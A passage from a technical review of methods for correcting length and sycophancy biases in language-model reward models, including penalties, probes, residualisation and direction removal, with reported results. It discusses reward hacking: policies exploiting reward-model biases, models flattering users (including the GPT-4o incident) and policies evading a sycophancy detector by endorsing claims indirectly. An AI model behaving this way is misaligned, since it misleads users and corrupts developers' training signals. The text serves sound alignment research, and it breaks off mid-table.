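When answers were about equally long, penalised training with a small β had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO with β = 0.5. A high β keeps answers short by limiting all change to the policy, while the penalty limits mainly length and lets the policy improve in other ways. The dialogue runs support this explanation. Ordinary DPO almost doubled its answer length in the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The penalised run kept improving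 for two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

Park and colleagues also found a problem with setting λ from existing data. They treated the trained policy as a reward model and measured how its implied reward varied with length. Reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the policy had written. The pattern also appeared in penalised runs. An audit set made from the original preference pairs would have missed most of this bias.

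### Letting λ adjust itself

Instead of choosing λ, a developer can choose a target length and let training find the penalty. After each batch, the standard rule from constrained optimisation updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average length − target))

where η is a small step size. The penalty grows while answers are too long and shrinks once they fall below the target. This removes the need to know the reward's scale, and λ can follow the covariance between reward and length as it changes. But at any moment there is still one slope for every prompt, with the errors described above. The developer also has to decide how long answers ought to be on average, which is no easier than deciding how much of the length bias is undeserved.

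A correction can also vary from prompt to prompt, but that doesn't guarantee a better result. Zheng and colleagues included one such method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, in their best-of-16 comparison. For all three language models, it selected longer solutions than the uncorrected reward did, and accuracy fell by 0.3 to 4.4 points. Its designers built it for ordinary reward models, so testing it on process reward models may be unfair.

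### Penalties in reasoning training

Reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer. Developers often train them on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This setup has no learned reward model that could be biased, and developers usually add a length penalty to save computation. But because accuracy can be measured directly, experiments in this setting show clearly when a penalty removes length that the model needed to answer correctly.

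If the penalty applies to every answer, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long wrong one. The easiest way for the model to raise its reward on a problem it rarely solves is then to give up early. The common solution is to apply the penalty only to correct answers, so that a correct answer earns 1 − λ × length and a wrong one earns 0.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) show in *Think Dense, Not Long* that gating alone does not protect accuracy. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on competition mathematics. The table gives the accuracy and average token count of one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, on grade-school problems (GSM8K), on a hard competition (AIME 2025) and averaged over four benchmarks.

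| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| Correctness reward only | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
| Gated linear penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
| Length limit during training | 83.2%, 1,138 | 25.2%, 8,879 | 66.7%, 4,590 |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

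The linear penalty eliminated the average gain from training. On the second model, GSM8K accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2% as solutions shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons. The first concerns how GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm used with the linear penalty, scores answers. It samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group average. Wrong answers earn 0, so their length doesn't count towards that average. If two answers in eight are correct and both run to 4,000 tokens, the comparison length is only 1,000, and each correct answer is treated as 3,000 tokens too long. With λ = 0.0001, the penalty reduces each correct answer's lead over a wrong one from 1 to 0.6. The second reason is that a single value of λ is too harsh for hard problems, which need long reasoning, and too lenient for easy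 ones.

The second explanation fits the results poorly. The largest losses, in percentage points, were on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, which is also where solutions shrank most. Another possible cause is that GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. When every answer to an easy problem is correct, only length makes their rewards differ, and the division scales that difference up to the same size however small λ is. This strongly pushes the policy towards shorter answers on problems where it has nothing else to learn. The comparison in the table does not isolate this effect, but the effect would explain why even a small penalty cut the length of solutions to easy problems by three quarters.

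Peng and colleagues' own method measures the length of each correct answer relative to the other correct answers. It limits the effect of extreme lengths and multiplies the penalty by the share of answers that are correct, so hard problems get almost no penalty. On average, its solutions were about as short as those from the linear penalty and almost 4 points more accurate. Some of the gain may come from the method's training algorithm, which does not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation.

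*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards brevity only in correct answers. The shortest correct answer to a problem gets the largest bonus and the longest gets a guaranteed minimum, so a long correct answer always outscores a wrong one. With this reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.6% in accuracy on olympiad problems, and its output became 46.3% shorter.

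The reward was only part of the method, because a penalty can favour short answers only if the policy produces some. Among 500 answers that a larger model gave to one mathematics problem, hardly any were under 1,000 tokens. Han and colleagues therefore cut some reasoning chains short during training and prompted the model to answer immediately. In a preliminary test without any training, keeping the first three quarters of each chain preserved over 90% of the correct answers, while keeping the first half preserved about three quarters of them.

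This kind of gate requires knowing which answers are correct. Most requests to a chat assistant have no answer key, so a developer can either gate the penalty only on prompts with verified answers or rely on another model to judge correctness.

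## Can a penalty cancel sycophancy?

A penalty on sycophancy is harder to apply than one on length, because a model has to determine both whether the response agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. If the model fails to detect agreement, the flattering response keeps its reward. If it labels a true claim false, the policy loses reward for correctly agreeing.

Agreement is hard to detect because people often imply their views. A user who asks why climate experts keep lying has taken a position without stating it, and a reply can accept that position just by answering the question. Shapira and colleagues suggest detecting agreement with a language-model judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state). They warn that any detector will be noisy and that a policy trained against it may exploit its errors. For example, the policy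 might stop writing "you're right" but still endorse the same claim through its choice of facts.

### A probe for flattery

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put the probe inside the reward model. As the reward model reads a response, the probe turns its internal state into a sycophancy score S, which is positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others. They then replace the reward r with

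r′ = r − λS

The researchers trained the probe on fewer than 400 examples in four sets. In one set, users gave opinions about language research, and any agreement counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on this set would penalise all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, where agreeing counted as sycophantic only if the user had misread the review. The other two sets contained open-ended questions and comments on poems. The probe they chose classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

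To set λ, they generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems and measured how much r and S varied among them. They chose λ so that the standard deviation of λS was, on average, 0.75 of the standard deviation of r. For example, if the standard deviations of r and S were 2 and 3, λ would be 0.5. This rule adjusts to the scale of the reward but not to the reward model's bias. A reward model that gave no extra reward for flattery would get just as large a penalty, relative to the spread of its rewards, as one that rewarded flattery heavily.

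The test used feedback on poems, a task with no correct answer. A language model commented on each poem once with no opinion from the user, once after the user claimed to like the poem, and once after the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback after each stated opinion was more positive than the neutral feedback. The "positivity gap" is the percentage of poems with more positive feedback after a claimed like, minus the percentage after a claimed dislike. It is 0 if the user's opinion has no effect, and 100 points if the feedback is always more positive after a claimed like and never after a claimed dislike. For Starling-LM, a chat model trained with RLHF, the rates were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

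Papadatos and Freedman then applied best-of-N sampling with N up to 32. They tested UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on human and AI preferences, on 300 poems. The gap grew with N under the original reward and shrank under the penalised one. They tested Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on AI preferences, on 100 poems. The original reward already reduced the gap, and the penalty reduced it further. They suggest that Starling-RM may not have been exposed to human labellers' bias, or may have been too small to learn it.

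These results describe two reward models from 2023, not current ones. They show that a penalty can reverse the effect of a biased reward under best-of-32 sampling, but not that the feedback improved. In the poem examples used to train the probe, the non-sycophantic comment was always the more neutral one. The penalty may therefore have favoured bland comments, which would shrink the positivity gap without making the criticism more accurate. The experiment also did not test whether the penalty made the model less willing to agree with users who were right.

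### The smallest penalty that works

Shapira and colleagues derive λ from the reward. They aim only to prevent training from making the policy agree with false claims more often than the starting model did.

Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and let p be the probability that the starting model agrees. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ the same average over its correcting replies. Training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, so the odds of agreement become

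p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀

Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing reply multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β). The odds return to their starting value when exp(−λ/β) · m₁ = m₀, which gives

λ* = β log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training does not increase agreement, and λ* is zero.

Suppose β is 0.5, every agreeing reply scores 2.0, every correcting reply scores 1.5, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Then m₁/m₀ = exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, and training raises agreement to 54%. A penalty of 0.25 reduces that to 41%. The formula gives λ* = 0.5, which restores the original 30%, and a penalty of 1.0 reduces agreement to 14%. A developer who wanted 5% agreement would need a penalty of about 1.55.

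As with length, errors in λ matter more when optimisation is stronger. At β = 0.05, λ* is still 0.5, but a penalty of 0.45 leaves agreement at 54% and one of 0.55 reduces it to 14%.

When scores vary, the penalty needed depends on more than the averages. Suppose half the agreeing replies score 2.5 and half 0.5, while every correcting reply scores 1.5. Both groups average 1.5, so a developer who compared only the averages would apply no penalty. But at β = 0.5, the high-scoring agreeing replies get so much weight that λ* is about 0.66.

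Shapira and colleagues also prove that, of all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the policy trained without it. This is because the penalty subtracts the same amount of reward from every agreeing reply. It shifts probability from agreement to correction but leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, so a clear correction keeps its advantage over a confused one.

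Calculating λ* for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. The researchers therefore also derive a single λ for all prompts with false claims, which keeps the average rate of agreement at its starting level. Agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

One study estimated how often a penalty might be needed, using questions from a sycophancy benchmark in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, it generated 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them with three open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the supportive replies scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling with another language model then increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced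 it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

The 30–40% figure may be too high or too low. The two sets of instructions also produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the difference may reflect a preference for encouraging language. Some of the "false" claims were not false. For example, in one prompt the question was "What is your favorite color?" and the suggested answer was blue.

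Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, and they describe that part of their work as theoretical. They cite Papadatos and Freedman's experiment as empirical support, but the support is only partial because Papadatos and Freedman applied their penalty to every prompt, set λ by a different rule and did not train a policy.

### When the user is right

The formula assumes that the penalty applies only to false claims. The table shows the rates of agreement after training in the worked example if the developer applies it to all agreement. The starting model agrees with 80% of correct users, and β is again 0.5. In the middle column, the reward model gives 0.5 for agreement and nothing for accuracy. In the last column, it gives 1.0 for agreement and 0.5 for accuracy. Together, these two rewards put agreement ahead by 1.5 when the user is right but by only 0.5 when the user is wrong, because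 the accuracy reward then goes to disagreement.

| Penalty λ | User wrong | User right, accuracy unrewarded | User right, accuracy rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 41% | 87% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 80% | 97% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 60% | 92% |

If the reward model rewards accuracy, a penalty of 1.0 on all agreement works well, because it cancels exactly the undeserved reward for agreeing and leaves the reward for accuracy. If the reward model does not reward accuracy, the same penalty makes the policy earn more reward for contradicting users, whether or not they are right. The policy then disagrees with 40% of correct users, twice as many as the starting model did. A developer who tested only prompts where the user is wrong would see the same improvement in both cases.

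Restricting the penalty to false claims would keep the results for users who are right at their top-row values, but only if the policy can also tell which claims are false. If it can't, a penalty of 1.0 on the 30% of users who are wrong has the same effect as a penalty of 0.3 on everyone. On questions with verified answers, a developer could reward correct answers directly and might not need the penalty.

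Fein and colleagues gave five current reward models multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer, to test how well the models distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct option highest when the user made no suggestion. Ideally, the model would then always favour agreeing with the user when the suggestion was right and never when it was wrong.

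| Reward model | Agreement with wrong users | Agreement with right users |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

DeBERTa, the oldest and weakest of the five models, hardly distinguishes between users who are right and users who are wrong. The four newer models do, but even the best of them favours the user's wrong answer on almost a quarter of the questions it can answer correctly on its own.

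The right-hand column also matters for choosing a penalty. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always favours agreement with right users, so a small penalty on all agreement might do little harm. Skywork-Llama-8B already scores another answer higher on 11% of these questions, and a penalty would probably increase that share. Some of those errors may be unrelated to agreement, since the researchers selected questions that the model had answered correctly once, and any change in wording would produce a few mistakes.

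### Why removing agreement removes help

Fein and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy by removing the direction in the reward model's internal state that separates accepting the user's suggestion from giving another answer. Their method worked much better for length and hedging than for sycophancy.

For sycophancy, they measured harmful agreement and useful agreement. Harmful agreement is how often the reward model favoured a wrong suggestion on questions it had answered correctly alone, and useful agreement is how often it favoured a right suggestion on questions it had got wrong. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, removing the direction cut harmful agreement from 50.0% to 36.2% but also cut useful agreement from 82.6% to 37.2%. On grade-school mathematics, useful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

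On average across all 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark, harmful agreement fell from 44% to 38%, while useful agreement fell from 51% to 27%.

The direction separates agreement from disagreement whether or not the user is right, so some loss of useful agreement was likely. The losses may be uneven because the reward model's scores also depend on its own estimate of which answer is right. A bad suggestion already has less effect when that estimate is correct. But if the estimate is wrong, the user's suggestion may be the main thing favouring the right answer, and removing its influence leaves the model's error uncorrected.

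Fein and colleagues found no linear direction that cleanly separated harmful agreement from useful agreement in any of the five models. Their classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Papadatos and Freedman's probe scored 94%, but that is an average over four kinds of example, and only the film reviews required the probe to separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. Judging whether a review is positive is also easier than answering many academic questions. The probe read a middle layer, whereas Fein and colleagues used the last, so the information may also be easier to extract earlier in the network.

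### Over-correction into disagreement

Experiments that train a policy directly against sycophancy, without subtracting a penalty from a reward, have produced similar losses. They show what a policy learns when resisting the user is the right response throughout its training data.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures two ways a model can change its answer. It can drop a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one and asks if it is sure, or it can correct a wrong answer after reading a note with relevant evidence. Before any training, three of the four open models tested gave in to pressure in 50–74% of cases, and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, in 17%. All four used the evidence in 54–64% of cases. They used the same note less often when the user presented it as an opinion, so they already discounted what users told them.

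The researchers then used DPO to train each model to keep correct answers under pressure. A second version, joint training, added examples of accepting good evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points, where less yielding and more updating are better.

| Test questions | Pressure training: yielding | Pressure training: updating | Joint training: yielding | Joint training: updating |
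|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Pressure training made the model yield less on all four sets of questions. But on fact checking it also updated less than half as often as before, and this drop was larger than the drop in yielding. Both behaviours improved on obscure facts, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable. Joint training prevented the loss of updating on fact checking and kept most of the reduction in yielding, but it made the model yield more on numerical questions. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had yielded least to begin with, and it yielded more on all four sets after pressure training.

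Ma and colleagues suggest that training against either yielding or updating tends to weaken the other because the neurons and attention heads that drive the two behaviors overlap substantially. This fits Fein and colleagues' difficulty in separating harmful from useful agreement in reward models.

Over-correction also appears when the user suggests the right answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) added a tentative but correct user suggestion to 1,000 questions that a model had answered incorrectly. Three models accepted 61–75% of these suggestions when only prompted to think step by step, but 27–47% after fine-tuning on examples of disagreement with false claims. The comparison does not include the models with no special prompt, so it gives only a rough idea of how much agreement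 the fine-tuning removed. The models, from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, are also old.

Rewarding correct final answers did not solve the problem, as models trained that way with GRPO accepted 36–50% of the correct suggestions. One possible explanation is that if the users in the training prompts are nearly always wrong, a model can earn full reward for accuracy by distrusting them. But models trained with Beigi and colleagues' own method, which also rewards each reasoning step for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer, accepted 65–80% and resisted false claims better than models trained with either alternative. The training signal therefore seems to matter as well as the mix of users.

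Training examples can also make a model more sycophantic. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which the training examples showed a model confirming users' correct answers to arithmetic problems. The model learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones.

A developer can guard against both agreeing with wrong users and disagreeing with right ones by including equal numbers of each in the data. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a dataset in which each trivia question appears once with a user who believes a wrong answer and once with a user who believes the right one. The preferred reply corrects the first user and agrees with the second, so a policy can't succeed by always disagreeing. An audit set for a sycophancy penalty needs the same balance.

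Over-correction could also make a model less warm or encouraging, even where the facts are not in dispute. Ma et al. and Beigi et al. measured answers, not tone, so their tests do not show whether this happens.

### When another reward favours agreement

A penalty fitted to one reward may be too small once a developer adds another. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

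OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update to focusing too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). It later said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

In the worked example, such a change could reverse the policy's behaviour. Suppose the original reward favours correcting a false claim by 0.3, so that training reduces agreement and λ* is zero. If a new reward based on user ratings favours agreement by 0.8, the combined reward favours agreement by 0.5, which is enough to raise the agreement rate from 30% to 54%. The developer now needs a penalty of 0.5, although the original reward model has not changed. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI's statements do not give the sizes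 of its rewards.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the update's sycophancy and that the company had asked testers to focus on tone and style, without specific instructions about sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in A/B tests liked the new version, and OpenAI launched it. The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting flattery because they relied on user approval, which the new reward was also training the model to win.

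## Can the bias be regressed out of a finished reward model?

Residualising, which means subtracting the part of the reward that length predicts, lets a developer estimate a length penalty instead of guessing it. If a straight line fitted to reward against length has a slope of g per token, the corrected reward is r − g × length. This is the same as a linear length penalty with λ = g, because the intercept adds the same amount to every response and so makes no difference. Lamparth and colleagues treat linear penalties and linear residualising as a single kind of correction, and a badly estimated slope does the same damage as a badly chosen λ.

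These methods differ in how they choose the amount to subtract, which responses they use to estimate it, and whether they subtract a line, a curve or something inside the network.

Even for a straight-line fit, the amount to subtract depends on which other features are in the regression. Suppose the reward is 0.2L + 0.3F, where L is length, F measures formatting, both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. A regression on length alone gives a slope of 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, because longer answers also tend to have more formatting. A regression on both features gives a slope of 0.2 for length. Subtracting 0.35L removes the correlation with length but over-penalises a long answer that has no formatting. Subtracting 0.2L treats that answer correctly but leaves some correlation with length, all of it due to formatting. Lamparth and colleagues use the second kind of coefficient.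 On the audit set, subtracting it removes the reward's dependence on length and leaves its dependence on the other measured features unchanged.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fit a curve instead of a line, so the correction can level off where the bias does. Their method needs no new labels and no retraining:

1. Score every response in the set and record its length in characters.
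2. For each response, take the part of the set closest to it in length, usually a third. Weight each neighbour by (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its difference in length and D is the difference for the farthest neighbour. A neighbour halfway out gets a weight of 0.67, and one nine tenths of the way out gets 0.02.
3. Fit a straight line through the weighted neighbours. The height of the line at the response's own length is the estimated bias.
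4. Give less weight to responses whose scores lie far from the fitted values, and fit again. A few rounds of this stop extreme scores from bending the curve.
5. Subtract the fitted value from each score.

Processing 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

The curve gives the average score at each length, so subtracting it makes the average corrected reward roughly the same at every length. This is right only if average true quality is also the same at every length, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption. In the earlier worked example, 0.3 of the 0.5 slope on length reflected true quality, but the method would subtract the full 0.5. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail for some sets of prompts, and they let the developer multiply the curve by a strength setting, γ, which ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (subtracting the full curve).

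They tested the method on 33 reward models from 2024 or earlier, using RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The average score rose by 2.93 points, or by 3.11 when they applied a fixed length penalty first. Five models got worse with the curve alone, by at most about one point. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character lowered it only to 0.209, partly because the models' scores differ in scale.

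Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from RewardBench itself, where always picking the shorter response is right on 60% of pairs and on about 90% of one difficult subset. A reward model can therefore gain accuracy on this benchmark by becoming biased towards short answers. The best average result came at γ = 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole fitted curve.

Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to train language models with DPO, taking the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts as a preference pair. Across four combinations of language model and reward model, full calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points compared with the original scores. Average answer length fell from 2,100–2,440 characters to 1,780–1,870. In all four cases, γ = 1 gave the best result, but it was also the highest value they tried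 in training, so the experiment does not show where over-correction would begin.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) later got less favourable results in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained the same two language models on calibrated scores and also reported the ordinary win rate. The length-controlled rate again rose in all four combinations, but only by 1 to 5 points. The ordinary win rate fell in three of the four, by as much as 7 points, and so did the score on MT-Bench, where an AI judge rates answers from 1 to 10. A judge biased toward longer answers would produce some of that fall even if the answers were just as good.

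Their results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, are easier to interpret. In its Easy part the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard part the wrong answer does. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on both parts.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
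| FsfairX, calibrated | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM, original | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, calibrated | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

The same settings almost exactly cancelled GRM's preference for elaborate answers but reversed FsfairX's. The reversal does not show in FsfairX's overall accuracy, because the losses on one part offset the gains on the other.

### Why pooling prompts goes wrong

Huang and colleagues fit one curve to responses to many different prompts, which can produce a large error even when quality is unrelated to length. Suppose the audit set has two prompts with two answers each.

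| Prompt | Length | Score | Score − 0.0082 × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 5.0 | 2.54 |
| A | 400 | 5.1 | 1.82 |
| B | 100 | 3.0 | 2.18 |
| B | 200 | 3.1 | 1.46 |

A line fitted to all four points has a slope of 0.0082 per token, but within each prompt, 100 extra tokens raise the score by only 0.1, a slope of 0.001. Nearly all of the pooled slope arises because prompt A's answers are longer and score higher than prompt B's. That difference has no effect on training or selection, which compare only answers to the same prompt.

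Subtracting the pooled slope leaves 0.001 − 0.0082 = −0.0072 per token. The longer answer to each prompt used to score 0.1 higher than the shorter one and now scores 0.72 lower. The correction has replaced a slight bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones that is about seven times as large. Yet the pooled correlation between length and corrected reward is exactly zero, so a developer relying on that usual check would conclude that the correction had worked completely.

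If the audit set has several answers to each prompt, the developer can subtract each prompt's average length and average score before fitting, which gives the correct slope of 0.001 here. Lowering γ to 0.12 would also work in this example, but the developer would need to know the within-prompt slope to choose that value. With real prompts, there may be no single γ that works, because the pooled and within-prompt slopes can have opposite signs.

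### Removing a direction from the internal state

Fein and colleagues avoid pooling by building their correction from pairs of answers to the same question. As described earlier, they find a direction in the reward model's final internal state and remove each response's component along it. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that internal state, h, plus a constant. With weights w and a direction p of length 1, full removal gives

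r′ = r − (w·p)(p·h)

This is also a linear penalty. The feature is p·h, the response's position along the direction, and its coefficient is w·p, the reward model's weight on that direction. The developer does not need to estimate a slope or know its sign. If the reward model penalises length, w·p is negative and the correction raises the scores of long answers.

To find the direction for length, Fein and colleagues had a language model attempt a set of grade-school maths problems 100 times each. For each problem, they kept one correct solution and one incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then wrote longer versions of the correct solutions, averaging 477 words. The direction is the difference between the average internal states for the long and short correct solutions. Because both sets of solutions are correct, the direction should contain little information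 about correctness.

The researchers then measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. Without a length bias, the rate should be the same whether the correct solution is short or long.

| Reward model | Short correct: before → after | Long correct: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
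| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa scored 83.7% mostly because it rewarded the long solution for its length rather than its mathematics. Without that cue, it did no better than chance. The four newer models were biased toward the short solution, and the correction closed most of the gap for three of them. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was not statistically significant.

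The newer models also show how correlations pooled across many prompts can mislead. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, the four models' scores rose with response length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, but in the controlled test all four penalised length. A developer who corrected for length using a slope fitted to the benchmark would have added a length penalty to models that already penalised long correct answers.

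To measure the effect of hedging, Fein and colleagues compared the same answers with and without an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". Before the correction, the reward models preferred a correct answer to a direct wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer was hedged. After the correction, the average penalty for each model was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

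After the correction, reward models favoured direct answers mainly where they could recognise the right answer, a useful distinction that the bias had hidden. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged one in 99.7% of the questions it could answer and 98.6% of those it could not. The correction lowered these figures to 65.4% and 33.7%. Across five reward models and four benchmarks, the corrected models preferred direct answers in all 20 cases when they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged ones in 18 of 20 when they had not.

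Removing one direction does not always remove the whole bias. Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell long solutions from short ones using the reward model's internal state, then removed the direction it relied on and trained a second classifier. The classifier's score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.996 to 0.509 for AllenAI-Llama-8B but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. A smaller model may spread information about length over several directions, so that removing one leaves some of the bias in place. For sycophancy, the method failed because it removed useful agreement along with the harmful kind.

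Shinoda and colleagues find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or words copied from the prompt, and fix each at its median value. This changes fewer than 2% of the neurons in GRM and fewer than 0.1% in FsfairX.

Shinoda and colleagues report that the method avoids the trade-offs of curve fitting, and it left accuracy on the Easy part of RM-Bench nearly unchanged. But accuracy on the Hard part also barely changed, rising from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and falling from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. When FsfairX chose the preference pairs for DPO, the longer response won 63.2% of the time before the edit and 63.4% after it. These results suggest that the edit under-corrects the bias. The policies trained on these pairs still had slightly higher win rates in most cases, but because the length bias of the data changed so little,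 some of that gain may be variation between training runs.

### How much of the direction to remove

Fein and colleagues removed the length and hedging directions in full. They varied the share of the component removed, α, only for stated confidence, where each answer ends with a label of low, medium or high confidence. For each question, they recorded which label the reward model scored highest on the correct answer and whether it could pick out that answer from the alternatives. A well-calibrated model should prefer high confidence on the questions it can answer. The table shows the correlation between the preferred label and picking the correct answer at each α.

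| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for both Skywork-Qwen models but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models, which were the best calibrated to begin with. Their preference for high confidence probably carried some useful signal, which full removal discarded along with the bias. At α = 1.5, which reverses the component at half its original size, almost no useful signal remained in any model.

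Half strength harmed none of the five models, but it did not improve Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. A developer can find the right strength only by testing several on questions with known answers, and it may differ between reward models.

The corrections had little effect on general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the hedging direction left it at 70.1%. The largest losses from removing length were 2.2 points for DeBERTa and 1.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

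Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the rewards. For one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction shrank the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2 but hardly changed accuracy. If the whole reward shrank in that proportion, training with the same β would be about a quarter as strong, so a policy might be less overconfident only because training changed it less. Rescaling the corrected rewards to their original spread would largely rule out that explanation.

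### A comparison under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues compared curve fitting with direction removal on the same five reward models. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, before and after correction. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The researchers fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

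On AlpacaEval, curve fitting reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The correlations among answers to the same prompt, which determine what best-of-64 selects, were quite different from the pooled ones.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval: original | Curve | Direction | GSM8K: original | Curve | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
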